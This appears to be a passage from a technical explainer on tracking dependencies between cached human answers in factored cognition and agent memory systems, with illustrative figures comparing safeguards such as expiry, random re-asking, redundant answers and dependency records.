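|---|---|---|
| Check every item | 1.00 | 0% |
| Trust stored results | 0.27 | 61.9% |
| Withdraw all results after any failure | 0.83 | 0.3% |
| Withdraw only dependent results (Tether) | 0.63 | 0.3% |

Withdrawing everything was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. With stored results alone, the agent published 55% of the items one step from the failure and 71% of those at least three steps away. People are therefore most likely to miss distant errors like the one in 702 × 5019.

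Tether depends on complete links. When the agent learned what an item depended on in one conversation and checked the item in another, Tether failed to store some links, and the share of unsafe items published rose to between 9% and 22%. The agent published one unsafe item out of 370 when the chain of links was complete, but 40 out of 81 when a link was missing. Unnecessary links only led to extra checks.

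Factored cognition should make dependencies between answers easier to track, because a workspace already lists its subquestions and their answers. A dependency would go unrecorded mainly if a worker used something she remembered from another workspace or looked up outside the system. If nobody recorded the dependencies, a model can try to infer them afterwards. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that proposes possible dependencies and then verifies each one, though it may miss some.

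Some consequences of a wrong answer can't be undone. In the system described in *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), retracting a belief also revokes the beliefs derived from it and withholds summaries until the system can rebuild them. But if an agent has already paid a refund because of the belief, the system can only log the payment as a lasting effect of the error. Automated tests also found a case in which the system failed to pass on a retraction, so the code that traces errors needs checking too.

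It is less certain how much tracing improves final answers. In a test of PACMI with 300 questions, switching tracing off raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had supplied the links themselves. A record of dependencies may be more valuable where people try to plant false information in a memory, a risk that the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) discusses.

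### What each safeguard costs and misses

The table compares ways of dealing with wrong entries. Suppose a cache contains 1,000 answers, people got 2% of them wrong, and the system uses each answer once a day for 100 days. Without any safeguard, 2,000 of the 100,000 uses are wrong. The comparison also assumes that workers' mistakes are independent and that wrong answers to the same question match.

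| Safeguard | Extra human answers | Wrong uses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 25 days | 3,000 | 2,000 | new mistakes in the replacements |
| Re-asking a random 3% each day | about 3,100 | about 670 | entries it hasn't drawn yet |
| Two answers before storage, and a third if they differ | about 1,040 | about 120 | later changes in the facts |
| Dependency records | none until a repair | 2,000 | any error that nobody reports |

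Expiry replaces most wrong answers with right ones, but it also replaces a few right answers with wrong ones. The expected number of wrong uses stays at 2,000, though each mistake lasts at most 25 days. Random re-asking does better for about the same work because it compares the new answer with the old one and asks a third person if they differ. Expiry could have the same benefit if the system kept the old answer for comparison. Collecting several answers before storing one takes the least work to catch independent mistakes, since it catches them before the first use.

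The methods rank differently when facts change over time. Three people can agree on the population of Canada, but their answer will be wrong a few years later. With expiry, an outdated answer stays in use for 12.5 days on average, compared with about 33 days for random re-asking. *Experience Rot* (2026) suggests that outdated records can do a lot of damage. Agents with one outdated example of a task succeeded 46% of the time and those with ten succeeded 26% of the time, while agents with valid examples almost always succeeded. An expiry date is therefore useful for a population figure but of little use for 50 × 5019, because the answer doesn't change.

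Dependency records show which answers relied on a wrong one, but they don't find the error itself, so they complement the other safeguards. Random re-asking finds a typical error after about a month, when some 30 answers may already depend on it. The records make it possible to redo only those answers. Software can keep the records, so people have to do work only when there is something to repair.

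None of the four methods catches errors that everyone makes. If half of the wrong answers are errors like this, asking two or three people before storing an answer leaves about 1,030 wrong uses instead of 120, and random re-asking leaves about 1,300. Without an independent test of the answer, such an error stays in the cache until someone notices that it conflicts with something else.
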